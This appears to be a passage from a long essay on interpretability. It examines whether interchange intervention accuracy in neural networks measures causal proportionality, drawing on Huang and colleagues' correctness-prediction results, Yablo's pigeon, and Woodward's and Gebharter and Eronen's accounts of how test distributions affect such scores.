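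Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and its AUC was on average 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. In the name task, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% on the poets' names, but counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997. The usual measure of confidence, the probability that the model gave to its own output, had an AUC of at most 0.767. The high AUC for counterfactual simulation contrasts with the low scores on new names in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, although the models, maps and measures all differ.

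The city task shows the effect of increasingly severe changes. Huang and colleagues put two example cities from the same country in the prompt, then asked about a city in another country. With ordinary prompts, the model was right 90% of the time.

| Country of the example cities | Model's accuracy | AUC, best confidence score | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
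| China | 88% | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence predicts as well as the learned variable when the prompt hardly affects the model, but much worse when the prompt does affect it. The learned variable remains predictive in both cases, which would be surprising if DAS had found a subspace that matters only on the training prompts.

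We can check whether the advantage comes from the variable or from the swapping by holding the method fixed and changing only the part of the state it uses. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict correctness directly from internal states. Averaged over the ten changes, a classifier on the learned variables had an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.71 for one on the last token of the prompt and 0.68 for one on parts of the state outside the variables. On ordinary prompts, the first two scored almost the same, 0.90 and 0.88. So the choice of which part of the state to use matters more on unusual inputs than on the ones used for training.

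### Prediction is not the same as fidelity

AUC measures how well the success rate of swaps separates prompts the model answers correctly from those it answers incorrectly, so it can be close to 1 on the new inputs without most swaps succeeding. Suppose swaps succeed 60% of the time on each prompt the model gets right and 50% of the time on each prompt it gets wrong. With enough swaps per prompt to measure these rates precisely, the AUC would be 1, while IIA would be at most 60%.

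The swaps also always go from an unusual source into an ordinary base. This is useful because it mixes kinds of input, as the failing swaps in the two-scale network do, but it leaves out pairs where the base is unusual too.

The success of counterfactual simulation also supports the suspicion that IIA rises when researchers drop the inputs that the network answers wrongly. The method compares the result of each swap with the model's own answer, right or wrong, so a wrong answer that came through the variable would pass. The method works because swaps from wrongly answered prompts fail more often.

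Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with AUC across many candidate subspaces on ordinary prompts. Subspaces with higher IIA predicted correctness better until IIA was close to 100%, after which further gains no longer helped. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables just as easily when its final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that, of two subspaces with similar IIA, we should prefer the one that better predicts when the model will be right.

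## What is proportionality, and which part of it does fidelity measure?

When two candidate variables have the same IIA, we need another way to choose between them, such as how well each one predicts when the model will be right. Philosophers of causation have worked on the related problem of choosing between descriptions of the same cause. Many appeal to proportionality, the requirement that a description have neither too little nor too much detail. A fidelity score is evidence about whether a variable has too little detail, but it doesn't show whether the variable has too much.

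### Yablo's pigeon

In Yablo's example, a pigeon named Sophie pecks only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet card, and she pecks. According to Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that the card's redness, not its scarletness, caused the pecking.

Yablo's definition relies on the idea of screening off, which Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, states as follows. P screens off the effect from Q if the effect would still have happened had P happened without Q. Redness screens off the pecking from scarletness, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson card. Being coloured doesn't screen off the pecking from redness, because she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. A proportional cause has to pass two checks:

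- **Enough detail:** the cause screens off the effect from every more specific version of itself.
- **No needless detail:** no more general version of the cause screens off the effect from it.

"Red" meets both conditions. "Coloured" leaves out a detail that makes a difference to Sophie, and "scarlet" includes one that makes no difference to her.

### The interventionist version

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, restated proportionality in terms of interventions, which resemble the swaps that researchers perform on networks. In his theory, causes and effects are variables with at least two values, and X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes X would change Y. Many descriptions of the card pass this test, including very fine and very coarse ones, so Woodward needed a further condition to choose among them.

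Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, quotes the proportionality condition that Woodward published in 2010. Under this condition, the description of the cause should give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and only that information. A cause variable violates the "only" part if its value can change without any change in the effect.

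To apply this to "scarlet", we have to decide what the alternative is. Blanchard (2020) considers the options in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the variable wrongly implies that Sophie would have ignored a crimson card. If the variable has a value for every shade, and a rule lists the shades that make her peck, everything it implies is true, but it separates scarlet from crimson, which she treats alike. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" has neither fault.

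Woodward later named two faults, falsity and omission. "Coloured" is a case of falsity because it implies that Sophie would peck at a blue card. "Scarlet" is a case of omission because it leaves out what Sophie does when she sees other red cards. This is compatible with Yablo's complaint that "scarlet" has too much detail, since the omission results from describing the card's colour too narrowly.

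Woodward and Yablo also disagree about what follows when a causal claim isn't proportional. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim that is not very proportional can still be true, but a more proportional one is sometimes more informative.

### Scarlet or cyan

Franklin-Hall objected that Woodward's condition doesn't select the variable it was meant to select. She considered a variable with two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable is accurate, and every change in its value changes whether she pecks. It therefore satisfies the condition as well as "red or not red" does.

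Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour and would have crashed at any speed above 30 but not at 30 or below. A variable with the values "50" and "20" matches the outcomes "crash" and "no crash" just as well as one with the values "above 30" and "30 or below". We can build such a variable for any event by describing the actual cause as finely as we like and pairing it with any equally fine state that would have prevented the event.

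Requiring the variable to cover every way the effect can occur or fail to occur would rule out "scarlet or cyan", but Franklin-Hall argued that this makes explanations too general. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her brain. The variable that covers the most cases then has the values "red card, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". Explanations this general are almost empty, and scientists don't give them.

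| Variable | Does each value settle whether Sophie pecks? | Do different values give different results? |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet / not scarlet | no, "not scarlet" includes crimson and blue | not always |
| a separate value for each shade | yes | no |
| scarlet / cyan | yes | yes |
| red / not red | yes, if nobody feeds, tickles or stimulates her | yes |
| red card, food, tickling or stimulation / none of these | yes | yes |

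The last three rows pass both checks, although only "red or not red" seems to be at the right level.

### What is wrong with "scarlet or cyan"?

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald argues that "scarlet or cyan" isn't a proper variable. A variable's values have to be exhaustive, so that at least one always applies, and exclusive, so that at most one does. A card can also be beige, and then neither value applies.

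McDonald adds that whether the values are exhaustive depends on which possibilities we are considering. Near a paint factory that produces only scarlet and cyan, those two values are exhaustive, and Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the card hadn't been scarlet. The proportional cause can therefore change with the background. This seems right, because if no other colours can occur, no card could show that "scarlet" was too specific.

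Blanchard allows a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, but shows that it gives a worse explanation than one whose values are red and not red. Changing the card to cyan is one way of making it not red, so the explanation in terms of red contains everything in the explanation in terms of scarlet and cyan, and it also covers crimson, green and every other shade.

A further reply combines Yablo's definition with causal feature learning, a machine-learning method for working out which features of, say, an image cause some behaviour. Suppose that every state x of the cause has a definite effect, written as a probability distribution:

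p(Y | do(x)) = the probabilities of the values of Y when an intervention puts the cause in state x.

For Sophie, the states might be hues from 0 to 360 degrees, and Y is whether she pecks. A value of a coarse variable has a determinate intervention effect if all the states it groups give Y the same distribution. "Red" has one because every red hue makes her peck, but "coloured" does not because only some hues do. The proportional variable is the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects. The definition also covers probabilistic effects, so "red" would still have a determinate effect if Sophie pecked at every red hue 90% of the time.

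Scarlet is a kind of red, and cyan is one way of not being red, so "red or not red" is a coarser version of "scarlet or cyan". The values of "red or not red" also have determinate effects, so "scarlet or cyan" isn't the coarsest variable whose values do, and therefore isn't proportional.

The definition also gives a reason to prefer coarse variables. If a variable has determinate effects on Y and makes a difference to Y, then so does every finer version of it. A coarser version may not, because merging states can mix different effects. So if pecking depends on whether the card is red, it also depends on whether the card is scarlet or cyan, or crimson or lime. None of those narrower claims implies the one about red.

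All three replies deal with "scarlet or cyan". McDonald's is the simplest, but each needs a wider range of possible colours than the factory's.

### Why not include food and tickling?

The replies to the opposite problem rely on the fact that someone can change the card's colour without feeding or tickling Sophie. In McDonald's account, a variable has to cover the possibilities for one kind of property, such as colour. Things that can happen together, such as a red card and tickling, belong in separate variables.

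Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, similarly points out that a blindfold would stop the red card from having any effect but wouldn't interfere with tickling. Separate variables for colour and tickling can represent this difference, but a single variable for "any of these" can't.

Blanchard argues that the broad explanation lacks information that the explanation in terms of red contains, namely that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the card had been blue and everything else had stayed the same. The broad explanation implies only that she wouldn't have pecked if the card hadn't been red and nobody had fed or tickled her. It leaves open whether someone was also tickling her, in which case she would have pecked even if the card had been blue. So neither explanation contains all the information in the other, and the reason for preferring "red" to "scarlet or cyan" doesn't apply here.

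The definition based on determinate effects gives "red or not red" only if we first limit the possible states to colours. If the states also include food, tickling and stimulation, the coarsest variable with determinate effects is Franklin-Hall's "any of these or none". The reason for limiting the states to colours has to come from a distinction like McDonald's or Woodward's.

### Is needless detail a fault?

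The replies so far leave open whether "red or not red" is better than a variable with a separate value for every shade. Christopher Hitchcock, another philosopher of causation, argues in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* that Woodward's later condition gives no reason to think so. His example is a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound picture on it, and the picture falls. We can explain this by giving the exact weight together with a rule:

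weight = 32 pounds; the picture falls if its weight is above 20 pounds.

This is accurate and leaves nothing out. Hitchcock thinks the exact weight is the better variable, because it also affects the cost of shipping the picture, whether he can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" is useful only for explaining what happens on this hook. In his reply, Woodward agreed that the exact weight and the rule together capture the dependence just as well. He added that we don't need more detail than the effect depends on, so the coarse variable is still good enough.

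Woodward had already dropped the ban on needless detail in 2018, partly because of an example from the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a function gives Y = 6 for both X = 3 and X = 22. It would be odd to object to "X = 3 caused Y = 6" on the grounds that X = 22 would also have given Y = 6. Woodward's revised condition favours explanations that more fully represent what the effect depends on. A variable with a value for every shade, together with the rule for pecking, meets this condition just as well as "red or not red" does. Blanchard is not fully convinced that the example justifies the change.

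Vaassen also keeps only half of proportionality, but as a condition on what counts as a cause. On his view, a cause can include too much detail but not too little. He imagines Dougie, who wears a hat on weekdays. If Dougie's calendar shows that it's Friday, he puts on his hat because it shows Friday or because it shows a weekday, and both explanations seem true. But suppose that Dougie wears boots only on Fridays. He didn't put them on because the calendar showed a weekday, since on a Tuesday he would have worn shoes.

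Vaassen's examples are convincing about what we call a cause, but they don't show that extra detail is harmless in an explanation, where a shorter description is easier to use. The determinate-effects reply doesn't settle this either. The statement about red implies the narrower ones only if we compare claims that state only that one variable causes another. Once we add the rule connecting the variables, as Hitchcock does, the finer variable loses no information. So the requirement of enough detail still stands after these objections, but the ban on needless detail is at most a preference for shorter descriptions.

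### From the pigeon to the network

Sophie's case maps fairly directly onto a neural network. The exact shade of the card corresponds to the exact state of some hidden units, "red or not red" to a coarse variable, and pecking to the network's answer. A swap changes the hidden state as an experimenter might change the card.

A coarse variable has enough detail if all the states it groups have the same effect on the output, whatever the rest of the network is doing. A perfect score establishes this for the swaps in the test. Take two sources, s₁ and s₂, with the same value of the variable. The high-level model uses only that value from the source, so it gives the same answer for both, whatever the base b is. If every swap succeeds, then

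net(b, s₁) = alg(b, s₁) = alg(b, s₂) = net(b, s₂).

The network therefore gives the same answer after either swap. In the two-scale network, B₁'s value "different" merges gaps of 1 and 1000, so it has too little detail, just as "coloured" does for Sophie.

A perfect score also requires the high-level model to predict the right answer. Suppose someone correctly groups the cards into red and not red but says that Sophie pecks at the ones that aren't red. The grouping has enough detail, but every prediction is wrong. Likewise, a coarse variable that groups states correctly could score 0% if the high-level model's final step is wrong. So a score of 100% shows that the grouping and the final step are both right, but a low score could come from an error in either one.

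Proportionality is relative to an effect, and the effect IIA uses is the network's answer. Suppose a swap in the two-scale network brings in a first-pair gap of either 1 or 1000, and the base's second pair matches. The output is 0.01 for a gap of 1 and 10 for a gap of 1000, but the answer is "different relation" in both cases. B₁ has enough detail to predict the answer here but not the output, much as "more than 20 pounds" is enough to predict that the picture falls but not what it costs to ship.

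### A needlessly fine variable also scores 100%

The original same/different network shows that IIA doesn't penalize needless detail. On 0/1 inputs there are 256 swaps of the two hidden units for the first pair. We can test four high-level models that all record the second pair as "same" or "different" but differ in what they record about the first pair. The rule for the answer ignores any extra detail.

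| What the variable records about the first pair | Number of values | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (it always says "same") | 1 | 50% |
| whether the two objects match | 2 | 100% |
| whether they match and, if not, which of them is 1 | 3 | 100% |
| the value of each object | 4 | 100% |

The one-valued model scores 50% because it is right only when the source's first pair matches. The two-valued variable is B₁, which has enough detail. The other two add distinctions that don't affect the answer, and their scores are the same.

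The four-valued variable distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), but the hidden units are in the same state for both inputs, so the four-valued model isn't an exact abstraction. Its IIA is still 100%, because IIA compares only final answers, and the model gives the same answer for both inputs.

The three-valued variable scores 100% because, under the definition based on determinate effects, any finer version of a variable with enough detail also has enough detail. In the extreme case, a copy of the whole network used as its own high-level model would score 100% on every possible test without simplifying anything.

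Comparing several scores can reveal needless detail, though. If we merge the three-valued variable's two kinds of mismatch, the score stays at 100%, so the distinction was unnecessary. If we then merge "same" with "different", the score falls to 50%. B₁ is the coarsest of these variables that scores 100%, so it is the proportional one under the definition based on determinate effects. But someone who tested only the three-valued variable would also see 100% and couldn't tell from that score that a simpler variable would do.

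### Is fidelity the same thing as proportionality?

*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a review of the philosophical debate, divides one version of proportionality into three criteria. The equation that connects cause and effect should be accurate in the situations it covers, exhaustive in covering all the relevant situations, and parsimonious, so that different values of the cause don't lead to the same value of the effect. Each has a different relation to a swap test:

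| Criterion | Variable for Sophie that fails it | What happens in a swap test |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | coloured / colourless | swaps fail and the IIA falls |
| exhaustive | scarlet / cyan | the test leaves out relevant inputs, which the IIA doesn't show |
| parsimonious | a separate value for each shade | swaps succeed and the IIA stays at 100% |

Fidelity arguably measures accuracy, meaning that a high score is evidence that the variable has enough detail and that its rule is correct. The argument about s₁ and s₂ supports this for perfect scores. But fidelity can't be proportionality itself if proportionality is supposed to explain why we prefer "red" to a list of shades. If a variable were proportional to the network's answer to the extent that swaps of it succeed, the copy of the network would be a perfectly proportional description of it.

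How much the two claims differ depends on which account of proportionality we accept. If Vaassen is right that only the requirement of enough detail matters, fidelity measures most of what matters about proportionality. Under Woodward's revised condition, the copy's extra detail isn't a fault in itself, but an explanation must also show people what the effect depends on. A list of millions of weights doesn't do this, even though it determines every answer.

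No one seems to have defended either claim in print. Vaassen, Woodward and their critics write about pigeons, poisons and gases, not swaps in neural networks. Geiger and colleagues present IIA as a graded form of exact abstraction. The nearest published connection is the definition based on determinate effects, which applies a grouping rule from machine learning to Yablo's problem. Philosophers have also tried to measure proportionality, as in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023), but they start from theories of explanation.

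The weaker claim also needs a stated range of inputs, because "scarlet or cyan" is accurate for every card from the paint factory but leaves out most of the cards Sophie might see elsewhere.

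## Does dependence on the distribution spoil fidelity as a measure of proportionality?

The need to state a range of inputs gives a critic an argument that fidelity can't measure proportionality at all:

1. Whether a variable is proportional to an effect is a fact about the cause and the effect.
2. A fidelity score changes when the tester draws different pairs of inputs, even if the network, the variable and the alignment stay the same.
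3. If a number changes while the fact it is supposed to measure stays the same, the number doesn't measure that fact.
4. So fidelity isn't a measure of proportionality.

Premise 2 is true, since in the two-scale network B₁ scores 100% on same-scale pairs, 87.5% on all pairs and 75% on cross-scale pairs. Premise 3 also seems right, since we wouldn't trust a bathroom scale whose reading depended on the colour of the floor. So whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 1.

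### A variable with only one value

The critic's best example is a test in which every swap gives the same answer. A high-level model that always gives that answer, and whose variable has only one value, then scores 100%. This happens, for example, if the test uses only the four 0/1 inputs in which both pairs match. Swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ between these inputs always leaves both pairs matching, so "same relation" is always the right prediction.

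The one-valued model can fail even when all the inputs share an answer. Eight of the sixteen 0/1 inputs have the answer "same relation", four because both pairs match and four because both mismatch. Swapping h₁ and h₂ among these eight gives 64 combinations, and half of them put a matching pair next to a mismatched one. The one-valued model scores 50% on this test, while B₁ scores 100%. But if the swap replaced all four hidden units, it would carry over the source's whole answer, and the one-valued model would score 100% again.

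A one-valued variable can't be a cause on the interventionist account. Franklin-Hall notes that the account's only restriction on variables is that they can take at least two values. Woodward's revised condition also rules out the one-valued model, because the condition starts from a specified effect. If the relationship is deterministic, every value of the effect must come from some value of the cause, and a one-valued variable can account for "same relation" or "different relation" but not both.

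This works only if someone fixes the possible answers before choosing the inputs. IIA has no such step, so it can be perfect when there is nothing for a variable to be proportional to. But the fault is easy to detect by counting how many different answers the swaps produce.

### Sophie with two kinds of card

The best reply to the critic rejects premise 1 on the grounds that proportionality also depends on the range of alternatives. Suppose Sophie's trainer shows her only scarlet and cyan cards. Then "red or not red", "scarlet or not scarlet" and a separate value for each shade all sort the cards the same way and predict every peck. If the trainer adds a crimson card, "scarlet or not scarlet" wrongly predicts that Sophie will ignore it. According to this reply, the score should change with the test inputs because proportionality changes with them too.

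But a card that nobody shows Sophie differs from one that nobody could show her. No other colours can occur in McDonald's paint factory, whereas there may be a crimson card in a drawer in the trainer's room. Even if nobody ever shows Sophie that card, she would peck at it if she saw it, and an interventionist counts this as a fact about what her pecking depends on.

Woodward accepts that proportionality is relative to the effect. Until someone specifies the effect, it's unclear which dependencies a causal claim should describe. The choice of effect reflects the investigator's interests, and he thinks no theory of explanation can avoid this. He also applies the condition by comparing candidate variables. "Scarlet or cyan" fully conveys how pecking depends on that variable's values, but it is faulty because "red or not red" captures dependencies that it misses. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*,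 a commentary on his later book, similarly describes choosing from a set of alternative variables. We prefer the one that correctly represents more of the dependencies, until we have covered every possible value of the effect.

Nothing in this makes the dependencies relative to the cards in the trainer's hand. Franklin-Hall's range is wider still. When she considers requiring a variable to cover every way of bringing about the effect or its absence, she includes every way the laws of physics allow. She grants that a defender may want a narrower range, but says it's not easy to find a principled one. Someone who defends a fidelity score by appeal to a range of alternatives also needs a principled reason for choosing that range, and "these were the inputs in our dataset" isn't one.

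Suppose that people only ever hang pictures weighing 5 or 32 pounds on Hitchcock's picture hook, which holds up to 20 pounds. "More than 10 pounds" and "more than 20 pounds" then predict the falls equally well, but only the second is right about a 15-pound picture, which would stay up. The rule that Hitchcock gives for the exact weight in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* also covers weights that nobody has hung.

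So these philosophers make proportionality relative to the effect, or to what could happen, but not to the sample that someone happened to draw. The reply to the critic therefore works only if the support of the test distribution matches the cases that could occur in the setting the claim is about. A test with two colours is the right one if the trainer claims only that "scarlet" predicts pecking in a factory with two colours, but not if her claim is about Sophie in general.

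### One crimson card in a hundred

Even if the tester gets the range right, the reply doesn't cover all of premise 2. The range determines only which cases can occur, but IIA also depends on how often they occur.

Suppose the deck contains 50 scarlet cards, 49 cyan cards and one crimson card. The variable "scarlet or not scarlet" predicts Sophie's behaviour correctly for 99 of the 100 cards. It fails on the crimson card because it groups crimson with cyan, and Sophie pecks at crimson but not at cyan. If proportionality depends only on the range of colours in the deck, the variable is exactly as faulty here as in a deck with equal numbers of the three colours, where it is right two thirds of the time.

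The same thing happens in the two-scale network. If 2% of inputs are large-scale and we draw bases and sources independently, about 4% of pairs are cross-scale. A quarter of the swaps on those pairs fail, so B₁ scores 99%. If half of the inputs are large-scale, it scores 87.5%. Both tests draw from the same 1,024 possible pairs, and B₁ leaves out the same information about the size of the gap in both.

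The critic can therefore revise premise 1 to say that proportionality is a fact about the cause, the effect and a range of alternatives. The conclusion still follows, because reweighting the same cases changes the score but not the range.

Counting only perfect scores would remove the dependence on input frequencies, since whether a score is 100% depends only on the distribution's support. But a random sample can't establish a perfect score unless it covers every case. If swaps fail 1% of the time, 300 in a row will still succeed about 5% of the time, so 300 successes are barely enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. The worst-case measures also avoid frequencies, but they don't capture how rare failures are.

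A yes-or-no standard would also reject most of the coarse variables that people find useful. Alexander Gebharter and Markus Eronen make this point about minds and brains in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*. Suppose two brain states realize the same mental state, but one leads to a certain further mental state with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.69. The details of the brain state then make a slight difference. Gebharter and Eronen expect such cases to be very common, because the causes of mental states interact in complex ways. Trained networks are similar, so a useful notion of proportionality probably has to allow degrees.

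### Graded proportionality also needs a distribution

Philosophers who measure proportionality by degrees run into the critic's problem themselves. Gebharter and Eronen use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a variable Y, called its entropy, is

H(Y) = −(the sum of p(y) × log₂ p(y) over all values y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Let I be the average amount by which our uncertainty about the effect falls when we learn which value an intervention has given the cause. Two of their measures are

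specificity of the cause = I / H(effect)

proportionality = I / H(cause and effect together).

Specificity and proportionality both run from 0 to 1. Specificity is 1 if the value of the cause determines the value of the effect. Proportionality is 1 only if the value of the effect also determines the value of the cause, so needless detail in the cause lowers proportionality but not specificity. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, had argued that "specificity" can refer to at least two concepts and that earlier measures mostly captured one of them. Gebharter and Eronen's measure of proportionality is 1 minus a rescaled version of Bourrat's measure of the other concept.

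We can apply these measures to Sophie. Take a deck with equal numbers of scarlet, crimson, cyan and green cards. She pecks at half of them, so the uncertainty about pecking is 1 bit. If we learn whether the card is scarlet, 0.69 bits remain on average, because one in three of the other cards makes her peck. The variable therefore gives us 0.31 bits. The entropy of cause and effect together is 1.5 bits, so the proportionality of "scarlet or not scarlet" is 0.31/1.5, or about 0.21. The same calculation for other variables and decks gives:

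| Deck | Cards that "scarlet or not" predicts correctly | Proportionality of "scarlet or not" | Proportionality of a value for each shade | Proportionality of "red or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet, crimson, cyan and green in equal numbers | 75% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 scarlet, 1 crimson, 49 cyan | 99% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |
| scarlet and cyan in equal numbers | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Red or not" has a proportionality of 1 in any deck with both red and non-red cards, including all of these. The other two variables score higher as the cards that expose their faults become rarer, and all three score 1 in the restricted deck. So graded proportionality depends on frequencies, as fidelity does. Anyone who accepts this measure must reject premise 1, even as revised, because the formula has no value without a probability for each state of the cause.

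### Whose frequencies?

Philosophers who use such measures assign these probabilities in more than one way. Gebharter and Eronen use the frequencies with which the values of the cause actually occur, and note alternatives, such as making all values equally likely. Equal probabilities measure how much the cause could affect the outcome rather than how much it does in a particular population. The choice can change the result a lot. In the deck with one crimson card, the proportionality of "scarlet or not" is 0.87, but it falls to 0.16 if we make the three shades equally likely.

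Even equal weights depend on what we count as one case. In the two-scale network, h₁ and h₂ have five possible states: no gap, and a gap of 1 or 1000 in either direction. B₁ scores 87.5% if we weight every input equally. If we weight the five source states equally and leave the bases as they were, it scores 80%, because the state with no gap never causes a failure and now occurs a fifth of the time instead of half.

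Actual frequencies avoid this problem, but they weaken the defence of fidelity. Gebharter and Eronen take the probabilities to be the true frequencies in a population, so their distribution is a fact about the world, whereas the distribution in a swap test is often the tester's choice. Geiger, Wu and colleagues, for instance, balanced their datasets between the two answers for good practical reasons, but nobody claims that the two answers are equally common in the world. Comparing fidelity with graded proportionality therefore answers the critic only when the test distribution represents a population that someone can name.

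Specificity handles the one-valued variable better than IIA does. Suppose 99 cards are cyan and one is scarlet. A model that predicts Sophie never pecks is right 99% of the time, but its specificity is 0, because a variable with one value can't reduce any uncertainty. If every card is cyan, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so specificity is undefined, which seems right.

Specificity handles rare difference-makers no better than IIA does, because any average over a population gives little weight to rare cases. For example, with 500 scarlet cards, one crimson card and 499 cyan cards, the specificity of "scarlet or not" is 0.99.

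### Is a lossy description a worse one?

Someone could defend a coarse variable that scores 99% as a lossy compression, which is a shorter description that gives up some information on purpose, as a compressed photograph does. The variable might be worth using because it is simpler, even though it fails on one card in a hundred.

Gebharter and Eronen have an example that lets us put numbers on the bargain. The fine variable has four equally likely values, and the coarse one groups them into two pairs:

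| | Fine variable | Coarse variable |
|---|---|---|
| entropy of the variable | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| uncertainty left about the effect | 0.791 bits | 0.828 bits |
| specificity | 0.195 | 0.158 |
| proportionality | 0.069 | 0.085 |

The coarse variable's description is half as long as the fine variable's and loses only 0.037 bits of information about the effect. The coarse variable scores lower on specificity but higher on proportionality, because the measure of proportionality lets a shorter description make up for some lost information.

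Woodward's revised condition doesn't allow this trade, because a variable that loses information represents less of what the effect depends on. Gebharter and Eronen argue that by dropping the ban on needless detail, Woodward in effect replaced proportionality with specificity. They think specificity is also the better guide to how many questions an explanation can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Judged by specificity, a coarse variable can at best equal the fine variable it summarizes.

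If they are right, fidelity is close to the quantity in Woodward's revised condition. Specificity and fidelity both need a distribution. Both reach their maximum when a variable has enough detail, and extra detail doesn't lower either one. Unlike specificity, fidelity also requires the high-level model to have the right rule.

I don't think the idea of lossy compression settles whether 99% is good enough. The 0.037 bits are an average over four equally likely states, and the loss would be different if the states occurred with different frequencies. Whether the loss is acceptable also depends on what happens in the rare cases, since a pigeon that unexpectedly pecks at a card does no harm, but a rare failure in a medical device might.

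### What the explanation is for

If the distribution should represent a population, we have to specify which one. Geiger and colleagues connect this choice to what we want to explain. Suppose we care only about one precisely defined behaviour, such as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. They find it hard to see what more we could then demand than a match between interventions on the algorithm and interventions on the network, even if the map between the algorithm and the network is complicated. They are inclined to say that such a match is enough for the network to implement the algorithm.

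This standard is generous, because with unrestricted maps any algorithm that solves the task fits almost any network that does. Geiger and colleagues recognize that many people will resist it. They describe a circuit for the same/different task that computes the answer directly from all four inputs. Another part of the circuit records whether the first pair matches, but has no effect on the answer. By redefining the circuit's variables, we can turn it into the model with B₁, B₂ and C. Yet if a child solved the task this way, we might not want to say that she had compared two relations.

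They argue that researchers rarely care about just one clearly defined behaviour. We see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere. A "task" is also usually open-ended and vaguely defined. A good explanation then describes the system's competence compactly and helps us predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces stand in the same relation. If she does this with the algorithm we attribute to her, and she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the original test didn't probe the general ability, and that her internal variable represents sameness at best within some limited domain.

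The two-scale network fails this kind of test. B₁ and B₂ give the right answer on all 32 inputs, so they are a fair account of that fixed mapping. But the new input (1002, 2, 1, 0) puts the network's hidden units in the same state as the failing cross-scale swap did. Both pairs mismatch, so the high-level model predicts "same relation", but the network outputs "different relation". Anyone who relied on the perfect score of the non-linear map that rescaled the gap would have expected the network to get this input right.

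Geiger and colleagues raise the same worry about learned alignments, which may find a variable that exists only on the training inputs. They suggest that an algorithm will predict behaviour on new inputs only if the network can sort those inputs into the same categories, for example by mapping a pair of arrows to "same" or "different". This is unlikely if the alignment relies on states that are foreign to how the network works. They tentatively give this as a reason to prefer linear maps.

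Huang and colleagues' results on unusual prompts are some evidence for this link between variables and prediction. They show that some variables found on narrow inputs remain useful on wider ones, but not that a high score on narrow inputs guarantees this.

Our interests decide which claim we make about proportionality, but not whether that claim is true. This answers a possible objection that dependence on the distribution makes proportionality depend on our interests, when it was supposed to be a fact about causes. If someone claims only that B₁ describes the network on objects that are 0 or 1, they are correct. If they claim that B₁ describes how the network compares objects of any size, the input (1002, 2, 1, 0) is a counterexample, whether or not they were interested in testing it.

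### A claim that survives the objection

The critic is right that a bare fidelity score doesn't measure proportionality. The arguments support a weaker claim about a score with a stated distribution:

*For a given effect and a given distribution P, fidelity measures how often a coarse variable and its rule have enough detail to predict the effect, counting each case as often as P produces it.*

Premise 2 doesn't count against this claim, because a score under a different distribution measures a different fact. The score is relevant to proportionality in Woodward's sense only if the distribution P covers the cases that the causal claim is about and the effect varies across those cases.

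## How should the evaluation distribution be chosen and reported?

The choice of test distribution should start from the claim the score is meant to support. Suppose a language model decides who may enter a concert, and it should answer "yes" if the ticket is valid and the visitor is an adult. A researcher claims to have found the part of the model's internal state that encodes whether the ticket is valid.

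The researcher has to say which behaviour the coarse variable explains. A variable that represents only whether a ticket is valid may be enough to predict whether the model answers yes or no, but not whether it tells the visitor that the ticket has expired.

The claim also needs to specify a population of inputs, such as the questions that door staff type, in the languages and lengths they use. The population should include questions that staff could plausibly ask, even if the dataset contains none of them.

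The test inputs should also include the finer states that each value of the variable merges. For example, "invalid" covers both expired tickets and tickets for the wrong day, and the claim implies that the model treats them alike. If every invalid ticket in the test has expired, even a perfect score is no evidence that the model treats tickets for the wrong day the same way.

### One alignment, five tests

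Suppose the researcher is partly wrong because the swapped part encodes only whether the ticket has expired, and the model checks the day somewhere else. Of all tickets, 80% are valid, 10% have expired and 10% are for the wrong day. 80% of visitors are adults, regardless of the status of their ticket. The model answers every question correctly.

After a swap, the model says "yes" if the source's ticket hasn't expired, the base's ticket is for the right day and the base's visitor is an adult. The high-level model says "yes" if the source's ticket is valid and the base's visitor is an adult. If the visitor is a minor, both say "no". For adults, they disagree in two situations:

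- The base has a wrong-day ticket and the source a valid one (0.1 × 0.8 = 8%).
- The source has a wrong-day ticket and the base has any other kind (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%).

That is 17% of pairs with an adult base, or 13.6% of all pairs. The same alignment gets very different scores on other tests:

| Test | IIA |
|---|---|
| tickets and visitors as they occur at the door | 86.4% |
| valid and invalid tickets equally common | 75% |
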